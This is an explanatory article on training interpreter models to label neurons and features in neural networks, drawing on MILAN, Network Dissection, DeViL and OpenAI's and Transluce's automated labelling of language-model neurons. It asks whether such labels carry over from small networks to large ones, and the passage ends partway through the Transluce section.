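# Training an interpreter network to label neurons, and whether concepts found in small networks carry over to large ones

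## What is the proposal, and what does it assume?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Developers choose the task and the data but not what the individual parts of the network end up computing, and mostly they do not know what those parts compute. Interpretability research tries to find out. One of its oldest methods is to take the smallest parts of a network, its neurons, one at a time and describe in words what each responds to.

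With patience, people can label the neurons of a small network by hand. OpenAI, which published an automated method in 2023, points out that hand inspection is hard to apply to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Yet people most want to inspect large networks, since they may not be able to tell from a model's outputs alone whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. The proposal is to train a second model, an interpreter, on small networks whose neurons people have labelled, and then use it to label the neurons of a network too large to label by hand.

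### Neurons, activations and concepts

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. This can be written as a = σ(w · x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w the weights, b the constant and σ the simple function. The output a is a single number called the neuron's activation. A neuron outputs one activation for each patch of the image in many image networks, and one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model.

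*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), the work closest to the proposal, describes a neuron in a scene-classification network that activates on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass with no animals nearby. In a well-known earlier case from language, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network in 2017 on Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which were favourable, and found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of the text. Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger cite that result in *Neurons to Words* as the inspiration for their own interpreter.

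Saying that a neuron responds to a concept means that its activation is high on inputs that contain the concept and low on other inputs. "Grass" is a poor label for the scene neuron because many patches of grass do not activate it, even though the label fits every patch that does. The claim covers only what activates the neuron, not how the rest of the network uses that activation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The label "periods" is correct whether the neuron indicates that the next word needs a capital letter or adds one to a count of sentences.

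Nobody can look at every possible input, so the evidence for a label is a sample. MILAN, the labelling system in the 2022 work, starts from the set Eᵢ = {x : fᵢ(x) > ηᵢ}, the inputs x on which the activation fᵢ(x) of neuron i exceeds a threshold ηᵢ. In practice, MILAN keeps the 15 images that activate the neuron most strongly and marks the region of each image where the neuron fired. These marked images are called the neuron's exemplars, and the people who write the labels see the same ones.

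### When a neuron is not a concept

Many neurons have no simple description. Fortune (2021) reported that OpenAI studied CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and found many neurons that fired for several different categories. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They are one reason Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, doubt that networks divide naturally into neurons. An accurate label for a polysemantic neuron would have to list every category it fires for, and it would be easy to miss one.

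A concept may also have no neuron of its own. CLIP recognises photographs of San Francisco and can often identify the neighbourhood, yet OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron. The network presumably spreads that information across several neurons. For each input, a layer with n neurons produces n activations, which can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space that represents one property of the input. It can involve several neurons, or just one if it lies along an axis.

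Superposition is a theory of why features and neurons don't match one to one. According to the theory, a layer can store more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer for general readers, shows how two neurons can represent five concepts. Neuron A at 0.5 with neuron B at 0 means "dog", A at 1 with B at 0.5 means "apple", and the other three concepts are the remaining corners of a pentagon. The drawback is that if "dog" and "heart" occur together, the network may process the combination as "apple".

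A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to undo the sharing. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature. When researchers at Anthropic tried this on a small network with 512 neurons, they set the number of features anywhere from about 2,000 to 100,000. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* reports that one of these features stood for God, and that a sentence from the historian Josephus activated it most strongly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, too many for people to label. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation on every input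 and has exemplars, so the proposal works the same way with features in place of neurons.

### The proposal, step by step

1. People study the neurons of a small network, usually through exemplars, and write a label for each.
2. Researchers train an interpreter on the resulting pairs. It receives the evidence about a neuron and learns to produce the label that a person wrote.
3. Researchers test the interpreter on labelled neurons that they kept out of its training.
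4. They run the interpreter on a much larger network, where it labels neurons that no person has looked at.

MILAN carried out the first three steps for image networks. Its dataset has descriptions of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, with three people describing each neuron.

"Small" and "large" refer to the subject networks, the ones under study. The interpreter can be bigger than either. For example, Puglisi and colleagues study a network that recognises handwritten digits, and they use only its first layer, which has eight filters. They train two language models to interpret this layer, one of which has 7.3 billion parameters.

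How much the size of the subject network matters depends on what evidence the interpreter receives. Fifteen marked images are the same kind of input whether they come from a tiny network or an enormous one. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) treats this as a defect, arguing that an interpreter like MILAN's is closer to an image captioner and that its labels are unfaithful to the network. The criticism is partly right, because such an interpreter has no direct access to the network and its labels can be no better than the sample of images. But for the same reason, an interpreter trained on small networks could conceivably work on large ones. Interpreters that read activations directly lose this advantage, because their input depends on the network's size. Puglisi and colleagues convert each image into 1,568 activations, then simplify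 these to a string of letters representing five levels from "zero" to "very high". A wider layer would produce a longer string, in which the positions would mean different things.

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three tasks: breaking it into parts, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. The proposal automates the second task. It assumes that neurons (or features) are the right parts, which polysemantic neurons put in doubt. It also assumes that the human labels are correct, so if annotators tend to miss a neuron's second meaning, the interpreter will learn to miss second meanings too. The proposal makes validation harder, because the labels that matter most are for neurons that humans haven't labeled.

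### How far an interpreter has to generalise

A report that an interpreter "generalises" can mean several things, and the proposal needs the most demanding of them.

The easiest test uses new neurons from the same network, some of which probably resemble neurons in the training set. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* describes a recent interpreter that stays within one network. A small add-on with a few thousand adjustable numbers learns from internal activation patterns paired with known descriptions, then feeds such patterns back into the same model for it to explain. Working within one network may be an advantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a language model explains itself better than other models explain it, even when the other models are more capable. If the same is true of neuron labels, success within one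 network will overstate how well an interpreter works on others.

Neurons in another network of similar size don't correspond by position to those in the first. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* explains that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. An interpreter that has memorised positions will therefore fail on the second network. It has to work from evidence about what each neuron does. The second network may also differ in design, training data or task, and MILAN's developers tested transfer across each of these.

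A much larger network can differ in all of those ways and may also contain concepts that the small one lacks, including finer versions of the small one's concepts. MILAN's developers did not test size separately. A good score on a second network of similar size would show that an interpreter does not depend on the quirks of the first, but it would be weak evidence that the interpreter works on a much larger one.

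### Skill and concepts

For the last step of the proposal to work in its simplest form, two things have to carry over from the small network to the large one. The first is the interpreter's ability to describe what a set of exemplars has in common. The second is the set of concepts, meaning that the large network's neurons would have to respond to the same sorts of things as the small network's neurons did. The two are easy to confuse because a failure of either can produce a wrong label. The table separates them.

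| | The interpreter names the concept correctly | The interpreter misnames the concept |
|---|---|---|
| **The hand labels include the concept** | Both networks have a neuron for grass near animals, and the interpreter writes "grass near animals". Concept and skill both carry over. | Both networks have the neuron, but the interpreter writes "grass". The concept carries over and the skill does not. |
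| **The hand labels lack the concept** | Only the large network has a neuron for brass instruments, and the interpreter still writes "brass instruments". The skill carries over without the concept. | Only the large network has the neuron, and the interpreter writes "noodle dishes". Neither carries over. |

The noodle-dish error in the table is real, but the change of network size is invented. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports that MILAN sometimes misnamed visual concepts that were new to it, labeling brass instruments as noodle dishes. In other cases it gave a vague description, such as "similar color patterns", or described the surroundings of the marked region instead of the region itself.

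An interpreter's ability to name a concept missing from the hand labels depends largely on where it learned its vocabulary. MILAN learned to describe neurons from human annotations, although some of its labels were more specific than the annotations it was trained on. A current language model has already been trained on a lot of text about brass instruments, so gaps in the hand labels should hurt it less. This gives some reason to be optimistic about the bottom left cell, but a model can have general knowledge without being good at interpreting networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) makes the related point that a specially trained model's success at reading weights is not evidence that a general-purpose model can do it.

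Vocabulary does not help to label a neuron if no word exists for its concept. OpenAI warns that some neurons could represent concepts that people do not understand or have no words for. This also happens in small networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite one that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect.

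The two problems have different remedies. If the skill fails, a stronger interpreter or more labelled neurons may solve the problem. If the concepts differ, more labels from the small network will add little, and somebody will have to label part of the large network or use an interpreter that can name things outside its training labels. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* argues that one cannot assume different models have similar distributions of features.

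### Where the idea came from

The proposal starts with hand labels on a small network and ends with machine labels on a large one. It combines two lines of work, and no single publication appears to set out the whole scheme.

The older line aims to automate what a human researcher does. A 2021 forum post, *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, argued that researchers should first understand small pieces of networks very well and mostly not worry about scale. It predicted that automating the literal steps a human takes would very likely be feasible in the long run, and cheap enough for even the largest models. It also cautioned that many neurons might be "complicated messes involving unfamiliar concepts". Other writers on AI safety proposed training a language model as an auditor, on examples that paired a deliberately altered network with a correct description of the change. In 2022,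 MILAN used an interpreter trained on human-written labels. OpenAI dropped the special training in 2023. According to *Meta-Models* (2024), its researchers wrote a neuron's activations into a prompt and asked GPT-4 for an explanation.

The second line of work trains a model on networks that are easy to produce or already understood, hoping to use it on others. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* summarises work by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who used networks compiled from program code, so that the right answer was known in advance, and trained a model to recover the code. Puglisi and colleagues claim that their method can interpret networks of any architecture and size, given enough computing power. Their demonstration does not test this, because it covers only the first layer of one small network, and the interpreter lists the shapes in an image rather than labelling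 neurons.

*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) gives the plainest statement of the small-to-large question, which it says earlier work largely leaves open. Its models predict a network's properties from its weights and do not write labels, but the motive is the same. Large trained networks are rare because they are expensive, and a model that reads networks costs more to train as those networks grow. The best design stayed accurate on networks up to 42 times wider than those in its training set, provided that the wide and narrow networks had been trained comparably, with settings adjusted for width by a rule that keeps learning similar across sizes. Performance was weaker without that rule, and the paper leaves differences in depth for later work.

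Ma and colleagues also point out that if the training of wide networks bears no relation to the training of narrow ones, nothing learned on the narrow ones can carry over, whatever the design of the model that reads them. An interpreter that writes labels may need only a looser relation, since it can use words from outside the small network, but the large network's neurons must still respond to things the interpreter can recognise and name.

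## Can an interpreter trained on hand-labelled neurons label another network's?

To some extent it can, at least for image networks. MILAN was trained on human labels from some networks and tested on others that people had also labelled. Its labels usually matched the human ones less closely on networks it had not been trained on than on those it had, but more closely than labels from Network Dissection, an earlier automatic method. However, agreement with human annotators is a weak measure of whether a label is right.

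### Choosing a label from a list

Network Dissection, which dates from 2017, picks each neuron's label from a fixed list of concepts. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, explain how it works. It relies on a collection of images called Broden, in which labels mark the concept that each pixel belongs to. For a given neuron and a given concept, the program compares the region of each image where the neuron is strongly active, M, with the region that shows the concept, L. It then computes their "intersection over union":

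IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The score is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The neuron gets the best-matching concept as its label if that concept's score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since the regions need to share only 4% of their combined area.

Network Dissection doesn't learn from labelled neurons, so it is easy to apply to a new network. A researcher runs the same images through the new network and repeats the comparison. Its weakness is that it can only use concepts on its list. For instance, MILAN labelled one neuron "splashes of water", and the list has no clear equivalent of "splashes". An extension called Compositional Explanations joins listed concepts with "and", "or" and "not", but it still cannot use a concept that isn't on the list.

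### How MILAN writes a label

MILAN writes its own descriptions, so it must first learn from examples. Its training data covers neurons from seven networks, including two versions each of AlexNet (an early image classifier), ResNet152 (a much deeper and more accurate one) and BigGAN (an image generator). One version in each pair was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted mainly by object, and the other on Places365, a collection of scenes. The seventh is DINO, a vision transformer, which differs in design from the other six and was trained on ImageNet without category labels. The AlexNets contributed 2,528 neurons, the ResNet152s 7,808, the BigGANs 8,736 and DINO 1,200.

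Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, summarised each neuron's exemplars in a sentence. Each description took about 30 seconds and earned the worker 8 cents. At that rate, 60,000 descriptions cost $4,800 in wages, so hand-labelling on this scale is quite cheap. The task did not include checking whether a description also fitted other images.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes two models trained on the results. One is a captioning model, which estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d after seeing the exemplars E. It works in three steps:

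1. A ready-made image classifier, ResNet101, processes each of the 15 images. MILAN's training leaves this classifier unchanged.
2. The captioning model collects the classifier's features from the marked region of each image, at several levels of detail from simple textures to whole objects. This produces one long list of numbers per image.
3. A second network reads the 15 lists and writes a description one word at a time, deciding at each word which images to draw on most.

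The other model is a small language model that sees only the text of the human descriptions. It estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write description d for any neuron at all. MILAN chooses the description that maximises

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

Subtracting log p(d) favours specific labels, because it raises the score of a rarely used description more than that of a common one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 0.01 for the neuron that responds to grass near animals, and gives "grass near animals" 0.006. On those probabilities alone, "animals" has the higher score. But people write "animals" often and "grass near animals" rarely, so the language model might give them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. With natural logarithms and a weight of 0.2 on log p(d), "animals" scores −4.6 + 0.9 = −3.7 and "grass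 near animals" scores −5.1 + 1.8 = −3.3, so the specific label now has the higher score.

If λ were 1, the formula would be the pointwise mutual information between the label and the exemplars, which measures how much more likely the label is for this neuron than for neurons in general. MILAN's developers found that this produced clumsy phrases because it penalised common words such as "the", so they used a smaller λ and applied the formula only to a shortlist of up to 50 descriptions to which the captioning model already gave high probability.

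### Agreement with human labels

MILAN's developers tested it by comparing its labels with the human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are. A language model called BERT converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities, so "dog" can match "puppy" even though the words differ. Researchers often rescale the result so that unrelated texts score around 0 and identical ones score 1.

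The measure is only as good as the human labels, and people often described the same neuron differently. Agreement between annotators averaged 0.25 and 0.27 for the two AlexNets, and 0.21 and 0.17 for the two ResNet152s. MILAN's scores are mostly higher than these, which seems odd for a model that learned from the annotators. This may be because it writes short, typical phrases that partly resemble what everyone wrote. Its labels averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, while people's labels averaged 4.5 words and used 4,600 different words.

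Bai and colleagues took 103 ResNet152 neurons on which at least two annotators had roughly agreed, and gave every neuron the same label, "depictions". On average, this uninformative label matched the human descriptions better than the labels from any real method they tested, with a BERTScore of 0.854 against 0.847 for MILAN. (These scores are much higher than MILAN's published ones, probably because Bai and colleagues did not rescale them.) They concluded that the human descriptions are too noisy to rank labelling methods. A small difference in BERTScore therefore means little, but a large one between two versions of the same interpreter is still informative.

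In the first comparison, MILAN's developers held out one network at a time and trained the interpreter on the other six. The scores for the held-out networks were as follows.

| Held-out network | Network Dissection | MILAN without the subtraction | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
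| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN beat Network Dissection on all four networks, and subtracting log p(d) helped each time. But some of its lead may come from writing style, because MILAN learned to write like the annotators while Network Dissection gives one-word answers. Compositional Explanations can express more than a single word, but it scored only 0.01 to 0.03. MILAN's developers attribute its low scores to a smaller vocabulary and overly complicated formulas.

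Holding out one network is also a fairly easy test of transfer. For example, when the ImageNet version of AlexNet is held out, the training data still includes the Places365 version and more than 17,000 neurons from other networks.

### Transfer from one kind of network to another

Other tests left whole groups of networks out of training. For example, the developers trained MILAN only on the two AlexNets and tested it on the two ResNet152s, then did the reverse. It scored 0.28 on ResNet152 and 0.35 on AlexNet, so labelling appears to carry over better from ResNet152 to AlexNet than the other way round.

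That reading is misleading, because ResNet152 is harder to label even for an interpreter trained on it. When MILAN was trained on 90% of a network's labelled neurons and tested on the remaining 10%, it scored 0.39 and 0.47 on the two AlexNets but only 0.35 and 0.28 on the two ResNet152s. These scores are a rough ceiling for each network. The relevant measure is the transfer gap, which is the score of an interpreter trained on the test network's own labels minus the score of one trained on another network's labels. The table below estimates this gap for each test. Where a test covers several networks, the own-label score is an average weighted by neuron count.

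| Trained on | Tested on | Score with own labels | Score after transfer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet152 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

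Measured this way, transfer from AlexNet to ResNet152 loses less than transfer from ResNet152 to AlexNet. The order also changes for BigGAN. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* calls transfer from BigGAN to the classifiers the hardest case because it has the lowest score, but the loss is largest from the classifiers to BigGAN.

These gaps are estimates, because the two scores in each row come from different sets of neurons. The own-label tests used between 115 and 499 neurons per network, while the transfer tests used thousands. The published scores have no margins of error, so a gap of 0.04 could be noise.

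The interpreters also had different amounts of training data. An interpreter trained on one AlexNet had at most about 1,240 labelled neurons. The interpreter trained on both ResNet152s had 7,808, at least six times as many, and still did worse on AlexNet, so a shortage of labels cannot explain that gap. The interpreter trained on AlexNet and tested on ResNet152 had 2,528 labelled neurons, while one trained on a single ResNet152 had roughly 3,500, so a shortage might explain part of the small gap there.

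Although AlexNet is the simpler network, the AlexNet-to-ResNet152 result does not clearly support the proposal. A small gap can mean that transfer works well, or that the interpreter trained on ResNet152's own labels performed poorly. Annotators agreed least about ResNet152, and a score of 0.32 may not be far above what a generic label would earn. Deciding between these explanations would require the score of a constant label on the same scale, which the MILAN study does not give.

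The other reason is that ResNet152 has about as many weights as AlexNet, roughly 60 million in their standard versions, although most of AlexNet's are in its final layers, which the annotators did not label. The main differences are depth and accuracy. The comparison therefore shows that an interpreter can work on a deeper and more capable network than the ones it learned from, but not what happens when the number of weights grows a hundredfold.

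The developers also trained MILAN on the six convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, and tested it on DINO. It scored 0.34, about the same as on held-out convolutional networks. They did not report a score for an interpreter trained on DINO's own labels, so the two can't be compared. Still, the result suggests that an interpreter shown only exemplars does not depend much on the subject network's internal design.

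In all these tests, the image classifier inside MILAN had already been trained on ImageNet, even when MILAN's labelled neurons came only from Places365 networks. Part of the interpreter had therefore been trained on images of ImageNet's objects, even if the interpreter had not yet been trained on labels for neurons that respond to them.

### Does a better interpreter close the gap?

A stronger interpreter might transfer better. Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023), in *DeViL*, repeated all 13 of MILAN's tests with two interpreters that contain a language model already trained on general text. In their own system, DeViL, a small network translates image features into a prompt for the language model, which writes the description with its weights fixed. The other, ClipCap, is an existing captioning system with a similar design.

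MILAN averaged 0.362 over the 13 tests, ClipCap 0.381, and the better of two versions of DeViL 0.384. Dani and colleagues acknowledge that the margins are small. Breaking down the average gives more information about transfer.

| Interpreter | Same network (6 tests) | Different networks (7 tests) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| ClipCap | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| DeViL | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

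The newer interpreters did slightly better on both kinds of test, but the drop from one kind to the other did not shrink. This comparison is rough because the two columns cover different mixtures of networks. Still, it is evidence against the idea that knowledge of ordinary language is enough to make an interpreter transfer, at least when the language model is small. DeViL's language model has about 125 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The extra knowledge did help in individual cases. For example, DeViL wrote "people and stadiums" for a neuron that MILAN's developers had listed among their failures.

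Like MILAN, ClipCap and both versions of DeViL had a larger gap from ResNet152 to AlexNet than from AlexNet to ResNet152. This asymmetry is therefore less likely to be specific to MILAN, though all the interpreters learned from the same noisy labels.

### What the errors look like

Average scores do not show what kind of mistake an interpreter makes. When MILAN labelled an AlexNet neuron's images of brass instruments "noodle dishes", it may have been reducing a mixed set of images to one familiar category. The human description of that neuron was "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", which suggests that it is polysemantic. MILAN made a similar mistake with a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes, leaving out the cupcakes.

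MILAN gave the vague label "similar color patterns" to a BigGAN neuron that an annotator had described as "sea life". The label may be true of the exemplars, but it would not be much help to someone searching the network for neurons that respond to fish. MILAN also labelled a DINO neuron that responded to crowds "athletes", describing the surroundings instead of the crowds.

In a random sample of labels from the transfer tests, many errors were milder. MILAN wrote "dog noses" where a person had written "noses", and "diagonal lines" where a person had written "horizontal lines". It also wrote "human hands" for "hands of a person", which is correct. BERTScore reduces these differences to a single score, so it cannot distinguish a failure of skill from a missing concept.

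### Using the labels on networks that nobody has labelled

MILAN's developers regarded the transfer scores as a sanity check and argued that the real test is whether people can use the labels. They therefore tried the proposal's last step, running MILAN on networks outside the seven that people had labelled.

MILAN's developers trained a classifier, a ResNet18, on photographs of ten kinds of object. Half of the training photographs had the object's name written in a corner, which encouraged the network to classify by the text instead of the object. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with randomly chosen, usually wrong, names in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without them. MILAN labelled 1,024 of the network's neurons, and 300 of the descriptions mentioned text, words or letters. The developers then deleted these text neurons one by one, starting with those that mattered least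 for ordinary images. Removing 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points.

The labels seem to account for some of the gain, because applying the same selection rule to all the neurons, without the labels, raised accuracy by less than 1 point. The 4.9-point figure is somewhat inflated, however, because the developers used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting neurons. When they didn't, the gain was 3.1 points. Both gains recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the misleading text.

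In another experiment, they used MILAN to look for neurons that respond to human faces in 12 classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. They searched its labels for words such as "face" and "nose" and checked the resulting neurons by hand. They found 142 face neurons in these networks, compared with 213 in the same kinds of network trained on ordinary ImageNet. The hand check catches false alarms, but the method misses face neurons whose labels don't mention faces, which would matter most in a safety audit.

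Both experiments are encouraging, but neither tested MILAN on a larger and less familiar kind of network. ResNet18 has the same general design as ResNet152, which was in MILAN's training data, and is much smaller.

### Comparisons with newer methods

Other research groups have since tested MILAN's labels without comparing them to the annotators' wording, and the results are less favourable. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how well a label predicts a neuron's activations across a large set of images, including those that activate it weakly or not at all. They used a separate model to rate how well the label fitted each image, then correlated these ratings with the real activations. This correlation is a form of simulation score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the label predicts nothing.

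Network Dissection scored higher than MILAN on a late layer of ResNet-50, another relative of ResNet152 (0.124 against 0.092), and on a vision transformer (0.034 against 0.019). This is the opposite of the BERTScore result, and it happened even though Network Dissection's list lacks many of the animal species that neurons in these layers respond to. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that the transformer scores may be unfair to both methods, which are designed to use a map of where in the image a neuron is active, because the transformer neurons supplied only one number per image.

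Human raters did not consistently favour MILAN or Network Dissection. Bai and colleagues showed people the ten images with the highest average activation for each neuron and asked them to rate four labels from 1 to 5. On ResNet-50, MILAN averaged 3.21 and Network Dissection 3.14. On a ResNet18 trained on Places365, MILAN averaged 3.14 and Network Dissection 3.33. The choice of images may have put MILAN at a disadvantage, because its labels describe the images with the highest peak activation.

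ResNet-50 and ResNet18 resemble networks in MILAN's training data, so a failure to transfer probably doesn't fully explain its weak results here. The labels themselves also seem limited, because a description of a neuron's exemplars can poorly predict how the neuron behaves on other images.

In the ratings study, the highest-rated labels came from an interpreter with no training on neurons. Describe-and-Dissect, which Bai and colleagues developed themselves, averaged about 4.1 on both networks. It captions a neuron's exemplars with a ready-made model, asks a language model what the captions have in common, and then generates new images from the suggested labels to test which label's images activate the neuron most. On the correlation measure it scored 0.153 on ResNet-50, also ahead of MILAN. But the best method there, at 0.241, picks from a predefined set of concepts, as Network Dissection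 does, so free-form labels are evidently not always better. Unlike Network Dissection, this method chooses labels to fit the neuron's whole range of activations.

Much of the later work on vision networks has also dropped the special training. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) contrasts MILAN's purpose-built captioning model with Describe-and-Dissect and with MAIA, an agent that uses software tools to run its own experiments on a neuron. These methods don't train an interpreter on one network's labelled neurons, so the question of transfer from that network doesn't arise, but their labels can still be wrong in a new network.

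Some language-model researchers have returned to training an interpreter on labelled examples. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* compares five interpreters of different sizes and families on feature labelling. All five learned to describe the same subject network, Llama-3.1-8B, and they generalised to features they had not seen in training. MILAN's transfer tests, by contrast, varied the network being described.

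## How do language models label neurons by the hundred thousand?

A language model's neurons respond to text, so their exemplars are pieces of text. A researcher can put these into another language model's prompt and ask what they have in common. Researchers have used this approach to label all 307,200 neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL and all 458,752 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Nobody can check that many labels by eye, so the method also needs an automatic score. The usual test is whether a model given only the label can predict when the neuron will be active.

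### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this test along with their labels for GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 served as both the interpreter and the simulator. The procedure has three steps for each neuron:

1. GPT-4 reads the neuron's exemplars, with the activations shown, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 receives only the label and some other texts. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
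3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones. This is the simulation score.

Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024) reports that researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 wrote each label from five 64-token excerpts.

To illustrate the score, suppose a neuron's label is "brass instruments" and the test text is "a shiny trumpet and drum".

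| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation | Real minus mean | Predicted minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| shiny | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| trumpet | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| and | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| drum | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Both sets of activations have a mean of 2. If a is the real activation and p the predicted one, with means ā and p̄, the correlation is

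r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²).

The products add up to 52. The squared differences add up to 48 for the real activations and 62 for the predicted ones, so r = 52 / √(48 × 62) ≈ 0.95.

Most of this score comes from "trumpet". The simulator failed to predict the weak activation on "drum", but that lowered the score only slightly. If it had predicted 9 for "drum" and 0 for everything else, the score would have been exactly 0. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because correlation measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the real activations, not whether they have the right size.

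A real score covers many more tokens. OpenAI's code pools the tokens of all the test texts before computing the correlation, as Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample would contain few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore mixed texts that strongly activate the neuron with random ones. Scoring on this mixture takes less compute, but it gives the strongest activations more weight than they have in ordinary text.

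The researchers also ran a check that took more computation, called ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's activations inside GPT-2 XL with the simulator's predictions, measured how much the network's output changed, and compared this with the change from replacing the activations with their average. A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than the average. Atkinson and Feucht report that the correlation was a reasonable proxy for this check, so the researchers mostly used the correlation.

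### How well it worked on GPT-2 XL

Most of the labels were poor. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives their mean simulation score as 0.151. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or about one in 300. The score is a correlation, and its square is the share of the variation that the predictions can account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% and 0.151 to about 2%.

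OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 did not understand many of the interesting ones. People also wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Later audits were harsher. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident labels, and Chen found that a rule that didn't use the label could outscore GPT-4's simulator on a sample of 400 neurons.

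A low score can mean that the label is wrong, that the simulator misapplied a correct label, or that the neuron has no short description. One experiment suggests that choosing to label neurons was a large part of the problem. Bills and colleagues started with random directions in the activations of layer 10. They had GPT-4 label a direction, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions had a mean score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison somewhat favors the directions, because the procedure adjusts them to raise the score. But it shows that GPT-4 could write and apply a label when a short description was available.

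OpenAI also raised scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its labels, by using more capable interpreters, and by changing the activation function in the subject network. Scores fell as the subject network grew, which is a bad sign for the proposal.

### Transluce's trained interpreter

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, kept the basic procedure but trained both the interpreter and the simulator. They labelled neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights.

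They began by collecting exemplars from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. A neuron in this network multiplies two numbers together instead of applying a simple function to one weighted sum:

a = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

Here z is the input to the layer, w₁ and w₂ are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The second factor can be negative, so the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Choi and colleagues therefore gave each neuron two sets of exemplars and two labels, one for positive activations and one for negative. One neuron activated most negatively on texts about places such as Portland and Puget Sound, and most positively on texts mentioning the "eastern sierra" and the "east coast".

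Next, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to write many candidate labels for each set of exemplars. The prompt highlighted the tokens with high activations, which led to better scores than OpenAI's original format of printing a number beside every token. To make the candidates differ, they varied both the exemplars in the prompt and the solved example that showed GPT-4o-mini what to do.

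The candidate labels for a neuron could differ a lot in quality. For one neuron in the last layer, the label "mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something" scored 0.08, while another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron apparently responded to spelling, and "stability" contains both "stab" and "ab".

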